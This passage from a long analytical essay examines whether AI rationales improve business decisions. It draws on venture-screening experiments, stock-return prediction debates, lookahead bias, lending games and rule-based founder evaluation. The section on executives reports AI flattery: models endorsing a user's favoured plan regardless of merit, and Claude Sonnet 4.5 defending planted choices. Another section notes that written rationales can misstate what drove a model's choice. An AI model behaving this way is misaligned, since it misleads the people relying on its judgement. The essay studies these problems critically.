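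Csaszar and colleagues nonetheless consider the analyses an advantage, because other people can inspect and debate them, whereas a manager's gut feeling is private. They are right, but written reasons can leave out what drove a choice. A model might prefer the vacuum cleaner to an app because physical products usually raise more money, but write about the size of the market and the team's credentials instead. A manager who studied the analysis would wrongly conclude that those factors drove the choice.

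They do offer some indirect evidence that reasoning matters. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, tended to predict fundraising better, and the scores accounted for about a third of the variation between models. But this was an exploratory analysis of 19 models, many from the same few families, so it doesn't show that reasoning caused the better predictions. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article on how far language models can handle strategic thinking, argues that many existing tests are not specific enough to show a manager which tasks to give a model.

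The study's human-AI teams were not really teams. The researchers put each evaluator's scores on a common scale and added them up after everyone had finished. Combining the best investor with the best model gave a correlation of 0.67, which is worse than the model's 0.74. If two sets of scores get equal weight, their combined correlation with the outcome is roughly

$$r_{\text{both}}=\frac{r_A+r_H}{\sqrt{2(1+r_{AH})}}$$

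where $r_A$ and $r_H$ are the correlations for the AI and the human, and $r_{AH}$ is the correlation between their predictions. Working backwards from 0.67 gives an $r_{AH}$ of about 0.58. The combination would have beaten the model only if this had been below about 0.29, meaning that the investor and the model had disagreed much more.

Giving the model more weight would barely have helped. With these correlations, even the best possible weights give about 0.74, the same as the model alone. The best investor seems to have known almost nothing useful about these projects that the model's ranking didn't already reflect. This is a much stronger result than the failure of a simple average, but it applies to people who saw only the same 500 words as the model. An investor who had met the founders might have had more to add.

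Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company makes a good model's decisions worse by letting people make the final decision. Their data show that this can happen when someone averages the model's judgement with a person's, but not what people would do after reading the model's reasons.

### Rationales in a real screening decision

A field experiment tested this at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for ventures with a social purpose, with up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 submissions to its 2024 challenge on global health equity, deciding whether each was good enough to go on to the next round. The screeners were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from its wider community.

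The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, and the same recommendation with a written rationale.

With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on an objective criterion, which screeners could check against facts, a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed it. On subjective criteria, which are matters of opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

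This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only if people can verify the answer. A screener can read the application to see whether a team has a prototype, but can't look up whether the idea is original enough, so they may accept a fluent argument. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a submission on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI gave a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them something to check. But screeners who already doubted the recommendation might have clicked more, and the researchers did not control who clicked.

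Later versions of the study look at whether the decisions got better. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but recommendations with rationales did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone.

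A 2026 revision is less favourable to rationales. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the revision found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, even though screeners followed those with rationales more. Both versions found that adding a rationale to a recommendation didn't help, but they disagree about whether people given rationales still did better than people with no AI.

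According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the revision, screeners who never saw the AI's recommendations agreed with 54 per cent of them, compared with about 75 per cent in both groups that did see them. The difference is about 21 points, so the earlier "19 per cent" probably meant percentage points. The two AI groups had similar overall rates, so the extra compliance with rationales must have come from particular recommendations. Wright and Okoone both report that these were mainly recommendations to reject. Neither gives the size of the effect on decision quality.

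Rationales for rejection led screeners to turn down more submissions that deserved to advance, and also to let through fewer that didn't. The researchers conclude that rationales led to fewer "productive overrides", in which someone correctly rejects the AI's advice, because people read the argument instead of checking the submission. In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, people who read the AI's reasoning similarly made less use of what they alone knew about a candidate.

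### If the experts were wrong

In this experiment, a submission counted as deserving to advance if a panel of four experts thought it should. Nobody knew which ventures would go on to improve anyone's health. If the panel made mistakes, decisions could match its judgements more often while becoming less accurate.

Suppose the panel is right about 80 of 100 submissions and wrong about 20. The AI shares some of its tastes, such as a liking for polished but conventional proposals. These invented figures show how screeners might then do:

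| | Right where the panel is right | Right where the panel is wrong | Really right | Agree with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 56 |
| With AI | 52 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 58 | 66 |

The AI raises agreement with the panel by 10 submissions but lowers real accuracy by two. This would count as a clear improvement in the experiment. Shared tastes are a realistic concern. In an earlier study by Csaszar and others, language models' ratings of start-up pitches had a correlation of about 0.5 with venture capitalists' ratings. Csaszar and colleagues now point out that such agreement could reflect shared biases.

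The apparent harm from rationales is uncertain for the same reason. If the panel wanted to advance ventures that would have failed, screeners who followed a rationale and rejected them were right. The study's most secure result is that rationales changed people's decisions, because measuring that change didn't require the panel's judgements or any other answer key. GPT-4 is much older than the models in the Kickstarter tournament. Newer models may give better recommendations, but they may also write more persuasive arguments for their mistakes.

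Even if the panel was right, an organisation has to decide which mistakes matter more. Suppose a full review costs £500 and a good idea is worth £50,000. It then pays to review any submission with more than a

$$\frac{500}{50{,}000}=1\%$$

chance of being good. If rationales persuade screeners to reject ten more submissions, the organisation saves £5,000 on reviews but loses £50,000 if just one of the ten was good. For a venture capital firm, reviews cost more. Lane and colleagues cite research that such firms consider about 101 opportunities for every deal they close, and spend an average of 118 hours on due diligence for a deal. They can't investigate everything, so a tool that makes them stricter may be more useful to them than to MIT Solve.

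*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to withhold AI rationales when screening ideas. It also suggests asking an AI for the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. This might counteract people's readiness to accept reasons for rejection, but might also lead them to approve weak ideas. The MIT Solve experiment, which compared recommendations with and without rationales, supports the first suggestion but doesn't test the second.

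They would also train screening models on how products performed after launch instead of on past screening decisions, which would stop the models from copying a panel's biases. But companies have launch results only for the ideas they chose, so this doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes that lenders and employers also face.

### When the AI agrees with the boss

MIT Solve's screeners were judging other people's ideas, but a chief executive who asks an AI about an acquisition may already want to make it. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. De Freitas and colleagues think this tendency is probably built into the models, and note that a model will develop or criticise an idea depending on the prompt.

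Suppose half of the plans a chief executive likes are good. An honest adviser who judges 75 per cent of plans correctly endorses one of them, and the chance that it is good rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A sycophantic adviser with the same ability endorses a share $s$ of the plans regardless and judges the rest honestly. With accuracy $a$, the chance that an endorsed plan is good is

$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{endorsed})=\frac{s+(1-s)\,a}{1+s}$$

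If $s$ is 0.6, this is only 56 per cent, so the AI's endorsement is very weak evidence that the plan is good. Its criticism is as reliable as before, because it criticises a plan only after judging it honestly. If it advises against a plan the chief executive obviously likes, there is still a 75 per cent chance that the plan is bad.

Ambiguity probably makes sycophancy worse. In Gurnee and colleagues' choice-blindness test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily defended planted choices on questions with no agreed answer, but rarely did so in control cases such as factual errors. Most strategic decisions have no agreed answer when a company makes them, so a model can give respectable reasons for whichever option the user prefers.

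The prompt given to the Kickstarter models did not hint at a preference, and each model compared every pair in both orders. The models may be less accurate in a conversation where an executive defends a favourite project, because they may simply agree. Managers can likewise describe the options neutrally and not reveal their preference. They can also ask twice in separate sessions, claiming to favour a different option each time. If the AI endorses the favoured option both times, its endorsement is not evidence for either.

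This won't help a manager who only wants support for a decision already made. De Freitas and colleagues observe that an AI may report bad news neutrally, but people can easily quote selectively from its fluent summary to defend that decision. They know of no tested remedy, and consider it an open question whether AI summaries strengthen or weaken this kind of bias.

### Helping managers think

An AI could also help managers understand a decision instead of recommending an answer. Theory-based strategists might prefer this, since it leaves the choice of theory to people. In a study by Heshmati and Csaszar, MBA students who considered a wider range of factors were better at predicting the success of Kickstarter ventures, so an AI that pointed out factors managers had overlooked might improve their predictions.

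The evidence so far is mixed. Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kanis and others (2026) in which using a language model could substantially change how many factors people considered and how deeply they thought about them. But this did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly under time pressure. A longer list of factors can include irrelevant ones, and people still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

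The design of the tool also matters. In Camuffo and others (2026), using a "routed copilot" rather than a general chatbot changed whether people evaluated the AI's output critically or passively delegated to it. This affected their confidence and how they revised their beliefs. Better habits of thought may well lead to better strategies, but people's confidence and changes of mind don't show that they did.

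AI may be less useful for finding a theory that competitors lack. De Freitas and colleagues report that separate sessions with language models tend to produce similar ideas, so companies that all ask for a new strategy may get much the same one. In the tournament, most versions of GPT-5 also produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Asking a model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired politician or an engineer who collects stamps, produces more variety. But some ideas come from people who have lived with an unsolved problem for years and built their own solution, and De Freitas and colleagues doubt that a model trained on text can replace that experience.

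In Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver’s Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux, who helped lead the MIT Solve study, says people can learn to ask an AI the right follow-up questions and verify its answers. Kickstarter would be a good place to test whether they can also learn from an AI how to judge ventures, because results arrive within weeks and nobody disputes how much a campaign raised. Researchers could show two groups of managers the same pairs of past projects and their results, and give one group a model's analyses as well. Both groups would then predict the results of new campaigns without help.

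Suppose managers who saw only the results ordered 56 per cent of new pairs correctly. Detecting an improvement to 61 per cent with 80 per cent power would then take about 1,500 judgements per group. If the judgements were independent, 76 managers in each group could provide them by judging 20 pairs each. The researchers would also need many more than 30 projects, so that the finding didn't depend on a single project.

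## Do explanations help investors and lenders?

Share price records go back decades, so stock investors have far more past results to learn from than people who back new ventures. But almost all price movement is noise, and the reasons for a forecast can only apply to the small part that isn't.

### How little of a return anyone can predict

Researchers usually score return forecasts by their out-of-sample $R^2$, which compares them with a forecast of zero for every period:

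$$R^2_{\text{OOS}}=1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t r_t^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the return minus the return on cash, and $\hat r_t$ is the forecast made beforehand. A perfect forecaster scores 100 per cent, and a negative score means that forecasting zero would have been more accurate. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) reports that the best machine learning models score 1 to 2 per cent for the monthly return on the American stock market. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) notes that scores for predicting returns rarely exceed 5 per cent.

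Suppose the market's monthly return has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. A model with an $R^2$ of 1 per cent reduces the typical forecasting error from 4.50 points to 4.48. Its forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the returns, so if both follow bell curves it gets the direction right about 53 per cent of the time. On a £10,000 trade, a typical forecast is for a gain of £45, while the unpredictable part of the return is typically about £450. The trade would lose money 46 times in 100 even if the reason for it was sound, so its result is almost no evidence of whether the reason was sound. Detecting the correlation takes about 783 cases, as with a hiring cue of the same strength, which here means 65 years of monthly returns.

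Individual stocks are no easier to predict. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast the next day's returns for American stocks from past returns. Most of their better models got the direction right just over 51 per cent of the time, and the best reached 51.74 per cent. Yet a portfolio that bought the stocks with high forecasts from one model and bet against those with low forecasts earned 46.5 per cent a year on paper, because a tiny advantage added up over many trades. That figure excludes trading costs, and the portfolio traded every day. Costs of 0.2 per cent a day would have wiped out the gain.

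### The dispute over very large models

Statisticians have traditionally preferred models with few parameters (adjustable numbers), partly because a large model can fit the noise in past data. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues for large models. It offers a mathematical proof, and evidence from the American stock market, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

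Their most striking model starts with 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. It turns them into 12,000 new features, each made by mixing the predictors at random and passing the result through a wave-shaped function. It then learns from only 12 months of returns. With so many features, it can fit those 12 returns perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the method picks the fit with the smallest weights. A strategy that used the model to move in and out of the market did well on later data.

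Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what such a model does. When features greatly outnumber months, the forecast is just a weighted sum of the past 12 returns:

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\,r_{t+1-k}$$

Each weight $w_k$ depends on how closely the predictors now, $x_t$, resemble the predictors that preceded that month's return, $x_{t-k}$. For this model the similarity is approximately

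$$\exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t-x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months look most like the present. For example, last month's predictors might be 0.3 units from the current ones, a similarity of 0.84, while those from ten months ago might be 0.9 units away, a similarity of 0.20. The method also adjusts for how much the past months resemble each other, but still gives recent returns most of the weight. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen, which investors call a momentum strategy. When the predictors fluctuate sharply, all the distances grow and the weights shrink, so the model also invests less in turbulent times.

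Nagel supports this account with three tests. First, a simple momentum strategy, with weights that decline steadily over 12 months and shrink in volatile periods, took similar positions and accounted for most of the complex model's abnormal returns. Second, he altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have stopped buying after rises, but this one continued and lost money. Third, he scrambled the predictors to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their persistence and volatility, and the model did nearly as well as before.

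This is one of the clearest explanations of an opaque investment model, and it didn't come from the model's list of inputs. A portfolio manager reading a feature attribution would probably have concluded that dividends or interest rates drove the forecast. The model did use them, but mainly to identify which months were recent. Momentum strategies occasionally crash, as Rahimikia and colleagues note, so a manager who knew the model was following momentum would know to watch for that risk.

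Other researchers have raised different objections, which Nagel summarises. Jonathan Berk points out that the published results average performance over 1,000 random draws of the features, an average that no investor could have earned. Daniel Buncic found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance. In *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, Fallahgoul (2025) derives how much data such a model needs to learn reliably. According to Nagel, this requirement rules out learning complex relationships from samples this small.

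Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They answer Buncic by arguing that averaging many simple models produces a complex model, so his comparison isn't a real test of simplicity. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Nagel's test with altered returns. Nagel has a much stronger case on the 12-month model. His result doesn't apply to every large model, though. He accepts that the same method could search decades of data for genuinely similar conditions, and that a model trained on many stocks at once may learn from a shorter period.

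Laguerre's results fall between the two positions. He studies models of the same kind and finds that they can outperform a forecast of zero, but only if the investor shrinks the models' weights enough. The weaker the signal, the more shrinkage they need. If the relationship between predictors and returns drifts over time, the signal has to be stronger. A trading strategy he built on these results did better than a standard strategy of betting on short-term reversals.

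### Predictability that nobody can use

In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen and his co-authors argue that the low scores partly reflect how little data the models have. A model with many parameters fits some noise, which makes its later forecasts worse. They calculate a lower bound $L$ on this damage from the predictors alone, and use it to correct the score:

$$R^2_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{R^2_{\text{OOS}}+L}{1+L}$$

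If returns were pure noise, the model would score about $-L$. Suppose $L$ is 0.375 and the model scores −10 per cent. This is worse than forecasting zero, but much better than the −37.5 per cent expected from noise, so the model must have found some real pattern. By the formula, true predictability is then at least 20 per cent, and the researchers get the same figure for the actual market. At 20 per cent, someone who knew the true relationship would predict the market's direction correctly about 65 per cent of the time.

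It would be remarkable if the market were that predictable and nobody had exploited more than a fraction of it. The researchers do report one success, in which their bound implied that changes in the Treasury bill rate were at least 10 per cent predictable, after allowing for the rate's own recent level, and a more flexible model then reached 10 per cent. But the derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every period, whereas real markets alternate between calm and turbulence. A model trained in calm months and tested in turbulent ones would score better than $-L$ even on pure noise, and the bound would imply predictability that didn't exist. Kelly works for AQR, a large investment firm that may use such methods, and Malamud advises it. The paper discloses both ties.

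The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since Nagel also thinks that several decades of data may be too little to learn a complicated relationship. If Chen and his co-authors are right, most of what could be known about returns is out of reach for both people and machines, so an AI couldn't explain it to investors.

### Why there may be no short reason

Even a model that has learned something real may have no short explanation. The talk slides for *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) mention neural networks for predicting returns that use more than 30,000 parameters. As a simpler, invented example, suppose a model adds up 1,000 independent signals, each of which explains 0.001 per cent of the variation in returns. Together they explain 1 per cent, which would make this a good model.

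An investor who asked for the five most important reasons would get five that are true and faithful to the model. But an investor who traded on those alone would get the direction right 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the full model. Confirming just one of them from monthly returns would take about 65,000 years. For any particular forecast, perhaps 520 signals point up and 480 point down, so the reason for buying is that slightly more point up, and no single signal made the difference.

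An analyst can still describe such a model as a whole, for example by saying that it tends to buy cheap companies with rising profits. That description may be enough to decide whether to trust the model with money, but it doesn't reliably explain why the model bought one company today and not its competitor.

Nagel's work shows that a model with many features can still be simple to explain. His model had 12,000 features, but one sentence is enough to describe what it did. An investor who hears that a model is too complex to explain should therefore ask whether anyone has tried to imitate it with a simple rule.

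### When a forecast is a memory

Language models give fluent reasons for buying or selling a share, but testing those reasons on past cases can mislead, because the model may have been trained on accounts of what happened next. Suppose an investor asks a model whether, in January 2020, it would have bought shares in a company that sells software for video calls. The model's answer is yes, because many firms may soon need their staff to work from home. But its training text included thousands of articles written after the pandemic that gave this same explanation. The answer may therefore draw on both the later rise in the shares and the reasons people gave for it afterwards. Telling the model to forget everything after January 2020 doesn't remove that information.

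Researchers call this lookahead bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures it with families of language models whose training text stops at different dates. Each model read news headlines and judged whether they were good or bad for a company, and the researchers built portfolios from the judgements. In one version, the model judging a year's headlines had seen no text from that year or later. In the other, the newest model judged all the years, so it had often read about what happened next:

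| Model | Average return, future unseen | Average return, future seen | Sharpe ratio, unseen | Sharpe ratio, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 0.283% | 0.330% | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 0.296% | 0.327% | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 0.059% | 0.097% | 0.86 | 1.46 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by its volatility. Access to later data raised DatedGPT-instruct's return by about a sixth and PIT-4B-FT's by almost two thirds. Some of this increase could be because the newer models are better at interpreting text, but much of the apparent skill remained when the models had not seen later data. The portfolios tested only the models' judgements, not their written rationales. Hindsight could help a rationale more than a verdict of good or bad, because a rationale has more content that the model could remember.

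*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives clearer evidence of recall. It estimates how far a model's forecasts reflect outcomes in its training data. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ended in December 2023, the estimate was clearly positive for the years before that date and fell to about zero in the following year.

Investors can hide names and dates from a model so that it has less to recognise. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What AI Sees in the Market (That You Might Not)* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo company accounts without names, dates or management commentary and asked it to analyse them as an analyst would. It predicted whether earnings would rise or fall with 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for professional analysts, though the analysts' forecasts contained useful information that the model's did not. But *Detecting Lookahead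 Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that hiding names leaves subtler forms of memory intact. The only certain way to avoid the problem is to use data from after the model's training ended. For a recent model, that covers only a few months, so an investor who makes one forecast a month would have only a few forecasts to judge it by.

### Amateur traders with three kinds of explanation

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, tested how people use explanations of an AI's stock forecasts. They recruited about 250 people online and analysed 734 decisions by the 184 who passed the attention checks, all of whom had little or no trading experience. Each person decided whether to buy or sell four stocks, and earned 50 pence for each decision that was correct based on the next week's price. Everyone saw a price chart with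 technical indicators, the AI's forecast and its confidence. Depending on the task, they also saw the three most similar past days (an inductive explanation), a feature attribution (abductive), a rule (deductive), or no explanation.

The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right half the time, whether it was confident or not. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Explanation | AI confident | AI not confident |
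|---|---|---|
| None | about 37% | 52.4% |
| Similar past days | 43.0% | about 48% |
| Feature attribution | 52.5% | about 38% |
| Rule | 50.5% | about 41% |

The figures with a decimal are from the article, and the others are approximate values derived from its regression. Cau and colleagues conclude that interfaces should show attributions or rules when the AI is confident and no explanation when it isn't. However, all four conditions average between 44 and 46 per cent over the two columns, which is worse than tossing a coin. Explanations shifted mistakes between the columns without reducing the total.

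They also had trouble telling good advice from bad. When the AI was confident and gave a feature attribution, people followed 46.1 per cent of its correct forecasts. They got 52.5 per cent of these decisions right, so they must have followed about 41 per cent of its wrong forecasts. With rules, they followed about 55 per cent of the correct forecasts and 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

The experiment's design makes the advice to trust a confident AI hard to apply, because the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. With a real system, high confidence should mean fewer errors, so explanations that make people follow it might help. It's also doubtful that the AI could predict much. Its accuracy was about 71 per cent, far above the 51 or 52 per cent that Rahimikia and colleagues found for daily forecasts. But the researchers had smoothed the prices, which makes trends easier to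 predict, and had picked the four stocks from about 500 because the model did best on them. The test period contained only 30 or 40 separate weeks. With so few, a handful of 500 models with no predictive ability would reach 71 per cent by luck, so the participants may have been studying explanations of predictions that were no better than chance.

### What people learned in a lending game

An experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, comes closer to testing whether people can learn from an AI's reasons, because participants lost access to the AI at the end. The 607 participants played investors who could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. The borrower could then repay, leaving both with 20 units, or keep everything, leaving the investor with nothing. Lending therefore earned the investor more on average whenever the chance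 of repayment was above 50 per cent.

The borrowers were real people who had made this choice in an earlier study. Investors saw ten facts about each one, including personality scores, patience, competitiveness, sex and whether they had siblings. They first judged ten borrowers without the AI, then 20 others with forecasts from an AI that was right 69.8 per cent of the time. A random 301 of the investors also saw coloured bars, calculated with LIME, that showed how each trait had raised or lowered the forecast. Everyone then judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. Nobody learned who had repaid until the end, so any difference in how the two groups changed their minds would have come from the explanations.

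The explanations changed how people weighed the traits, and the change lasted after the AI was removed, but it was not reliably an improvement. People accepted the AI's reasons more readily when those reasons confirmed what they already believed, so their misconceptions could persist. The counsellors at the European employment agency reacted similarly.

Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, these investors had no way to check a lesson. If the bars showed that a borrower's competitiveness counted against him, the investors couldn't look up whether competitive people repay less often. The bars described the model's behaviour near one case, and the model was wrong about three times in ten. A trait can also help predict repayment even if a lender shouldn't use it. In one of the researchers' illustrations, being male lowers a borrower's forecast by 10 percentage points, and in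 many countries a bank that acted on this would break the law.

The game gave investors no feedback so that they could learn only from the AI. A real loan officer would eventually see which borrowers repaid, and could discover that a reason was wrong. How quickly that happens depends on how many separate results the officer or the bank sees.

### Many loans and few bets

Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers who recently changed jobs are riskier. If 6 per cent of them default, compared with 5 per cent of other borrowers, the bank needs about 8,150 loans to each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large lender can collect these in a year or two. It still won't know whether the people it refused would have defaulted, but it can test whether a reason is good within a loan officer's career.

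Fund managers can do the same calculation with what finance textbooks call the fundamental law of active management. arpitrage, in *Signal and Noise*, a set of course notes from New York University's business school, gives it as

$$\text{information ratio}\approx\text{IC}\times\sqrt{\text{BR}}$$

where IC is the correlation between forecasts and results, and BR is the number of independent bets a year. A manager whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with results and who makes 20 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 0.45, and would need about 39 years to show that this was skill. A trading firm with the same correlation and 1,000 independent bets a year would need about nine months.

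Independent investments are hard to find. A manager who buys 50 oil companies for 50 different reasons has mostly made one bet on the oil price. If the price rises, all 50 reasons will seem right. When an AI writes a separate rationale for each company, the shared bet is easier to overlook, because the rationales may differ more than the investments do.

Loans have a milder version of the same problem. Most defaults have private causes, such as illness or divorce, but a recession causes many borrowers to default at once. Data on a million mortgages from years of rising house prices are little help in predicting which borrowers will default when prices fall.

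A loan officer can also check more of an AI's explanation than a portfolio manager can. If the AI recommends refusal because the applicant's income has dropped by a third, the officer can look at the bank statements and may find that the software missed a second account. This check catches some errors, though it doesn't show whether the applicant will default. A portfolio manager who reads that a company's growth is "not yet reflected in the price" has no comparable document to check the claim against.

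### The price of a readable model

Some investors, such as Dan Philps, would rather use models they can read than rely on explanations of opaque ones. arpitrage gives the best practical argument for this view, which is that people who don't know what a strategy is doing don't know which risks they are taking or what might go wrong when the world changes.

Kelly, Malamud and their supporters reply that investors who use simple models give up profits. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) counts at least six papers that challenge Kelly and Malamud's findings but still favours their view. There is independent evidence that complexity can help. In Rahimikia and colleagues' tests on American stocks, simple linear regression had an average $R^2$ of −0.47 per cent, while CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had −0.10 per cent and produced much better portfolios. But when the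 researchers added data from other countries, linear regression's $R^2$ rose above zero and the tree models got slightly worse. How much performance investors lose by using a readable model therefore depends on the data.

Trading costs may further reduce what an investor loses by using a simpler model. arpitrage describes research by Esakia and Goltz, who found that the gains from complicated, non-linear patterns seem to disappear after realistic costs, because exploiting them takes so much trading. The gains from using more kinds of information remained. If that holds generally, an investor could use a model that adds up many inputs in a simple way and lose little. Such a model would be readable in that anyone could follow the sum, though doing so would be tedious with hundreds of inputs.

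A fund is unlikely to be able to tell from its own returns whether an opaque model outperforms a readable one. Suppose the opaque model has an information ratio of 0.5 and the readable one 0.4. On £100 million, with returns that vary by 4 percentage points a year around the benchmark, the opaque model earns an average of £400,000 a year more than the readable one. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.8, the fund would have to run them side by side for about 314 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

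Readability has another drawback for investors that lenders hardly face. A trading rule can stop working when competitors copy it, and a rule that fits on one page is easy to copy. Fund managers therefore have a reason to want explanations that only they can see. By contrast, a bank's rule about income keeps working when every other bank knows it, because borrowers with too much debt don't start repaying as a result.

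## Can an AI's reasons be turned into claims that data can test?

A bank can test its rule about income because the rule covers every borrower, whereas an AI's reasons usually cover only one case. Suppose a model recommends a start-up, and the stated reason is that its founder has sold a company before. It is hard to find out whether the earlier sale affected the recommendation. But an investor can restate the reason as a general claim, that founders who have sold a company succeed more often than others, and check it against records of founders the model has never seen. The claim can be true even if the earlier sale had no effect on the recommendation.

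Chess players could check AlphaZero's lessons on the board in much the same way. But if a model has learned something that nobody manages to restate as a general claim, that part of its judgement stays opaque.

### Reasons written in hindsight

The most direct attempts to turn an AI's reasons into testable claims come from venture capital. In *Reasoning-Based AI for Startup Evaluation (R.A.I.S.E.)*, Preuveneers, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini the profiles of 100 founders whose start-ups had succeeded and 100 whose start-ups had failed, and asked it to explain each outcome. The model condensed each explanation into an if-then rule, combined the rules into a short policy and used the policy to judge other founders. For example, it attributed one founder's success to his MIT education, his jobs at Google Brain and OpenAI, and his network. The resulting rule was that founders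 who attended top universities, held leadership roles at major technology companies and have large networks are likely to succeed.

If the prompt includes the outcome, a model can find a reason for it in almost any career. In an example from *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), the model explained a success partly by the founder's "diverse background" in finance, renewable energy, real estate and software. If the start-up had failed, the model could have described the same career as unfocused.

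Hindsight matters less if the rules are then tested on new founders. The R.A.I.S.E. test was too small to show much, with only 60 founders, 10 of whom had succeeded. The final version had a precision of 34.6 per cent, the share of its recommended founders who had succeeded. Together with its reported accuracy, this implies 9 successes among 26 recommendations. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 54 per cent, and choosing at random would give 17 per cent. The researchers also compared several versions on the same 60 founders, which favours whichever version happened to fit that sample.

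The LLM-AR researchers used more data and added a statistical check. Of their 6,000 founders, 10 per cent had succeeded. The model attached a probability to each rule, and software compared this with the actual rate among founders who matched the rule. The model then revised its rules and dropped weak ones. On founders held back for testing, precision averaged 59.5 per cent, but the system found only 8.7 per cent of the successful founders.

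The check is necessary because a rule can sound informative when it isn't. One rule in a published example gives founders with weak educational records an 89 per cent chance of failure. But 90 per cent of all the founders in the data failed, so the rule, if anything, indicates a slightly lower risk than average. The researchers instruct the model to remove such rules.

### A common test

In the same year, *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test covering 9,000 American founders. A founder counts as successful if the company was sold or listed on the stock market at a value of more than $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. The researchers set the success rate in the test at 9 per cent, although they estimate the real rate at about 1.9 per cent.

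They scored systems on precision and recall, the share of all successful founders that a system finds. The $F_{0.5}$ score combines the two and gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{0.25\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a system picks 100 of the 9,000 founders and 40 of them succeed. Its precision is 40 per cent, but it has found only 40 of the 810 successes, so its $F_{0.5}$ is 16.5 per cent. If it picks 400 founders and 120 succeed, precision falls to 30 per cent but $F_{0.5}$ rises to 24.9 per cent. Among nine language models, GPT-4o had the highest $F_{0.5}$, at 25.1 per cent. Of the founders GPT-5 picked, 53.7 per cent succeeded, but it found only 4.3 per cent of the successes, so its $F_{0.5}$ was 16.2 per cent.

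A language model might recognise a famous founder and recall what happened. Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates, then asked models to identify 300 successful founders from what remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 15.1 per cent with web search, and DeepSeek-R1 identified 1.3 per cent without it.

Even a 1.3 per cent recognition rate could matter for a model that picks very few founders. It amounts to about 11 of the 810 successes, and GPT-5 found only about 35. If GPT-5 recognised and picked those 11, recognition would account for almost a third of its correct picks. The researchers looked for signs of recognition in one part of the data and found no explicit identifications in the models' outputs.

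### Rules that run as code

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) removed the language model from the judging step. GPT-5.2 read 120 founder profiles, half of them successful, and wrote 30 rules as short pieces of code. One rule checks whether the founder attended a top-ten university, and another whether the founder has previously sold a company or listed one on the stock market. Ordinary software then applied every rule to the 4,500 founders in the public half of VCBench. The code gives the same answer each time it reads the same profile, and it can't recognise individual founders.

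The researchers kept a rule if the founders it matched succeeded more often than average, the difference was significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the rule covered between 1 and 50 per cent of founders. They then gave the model information about founders whose outcomes the rules had predicted badly, and it wrote 30 more rules. A simple formula combined the rules that passed.

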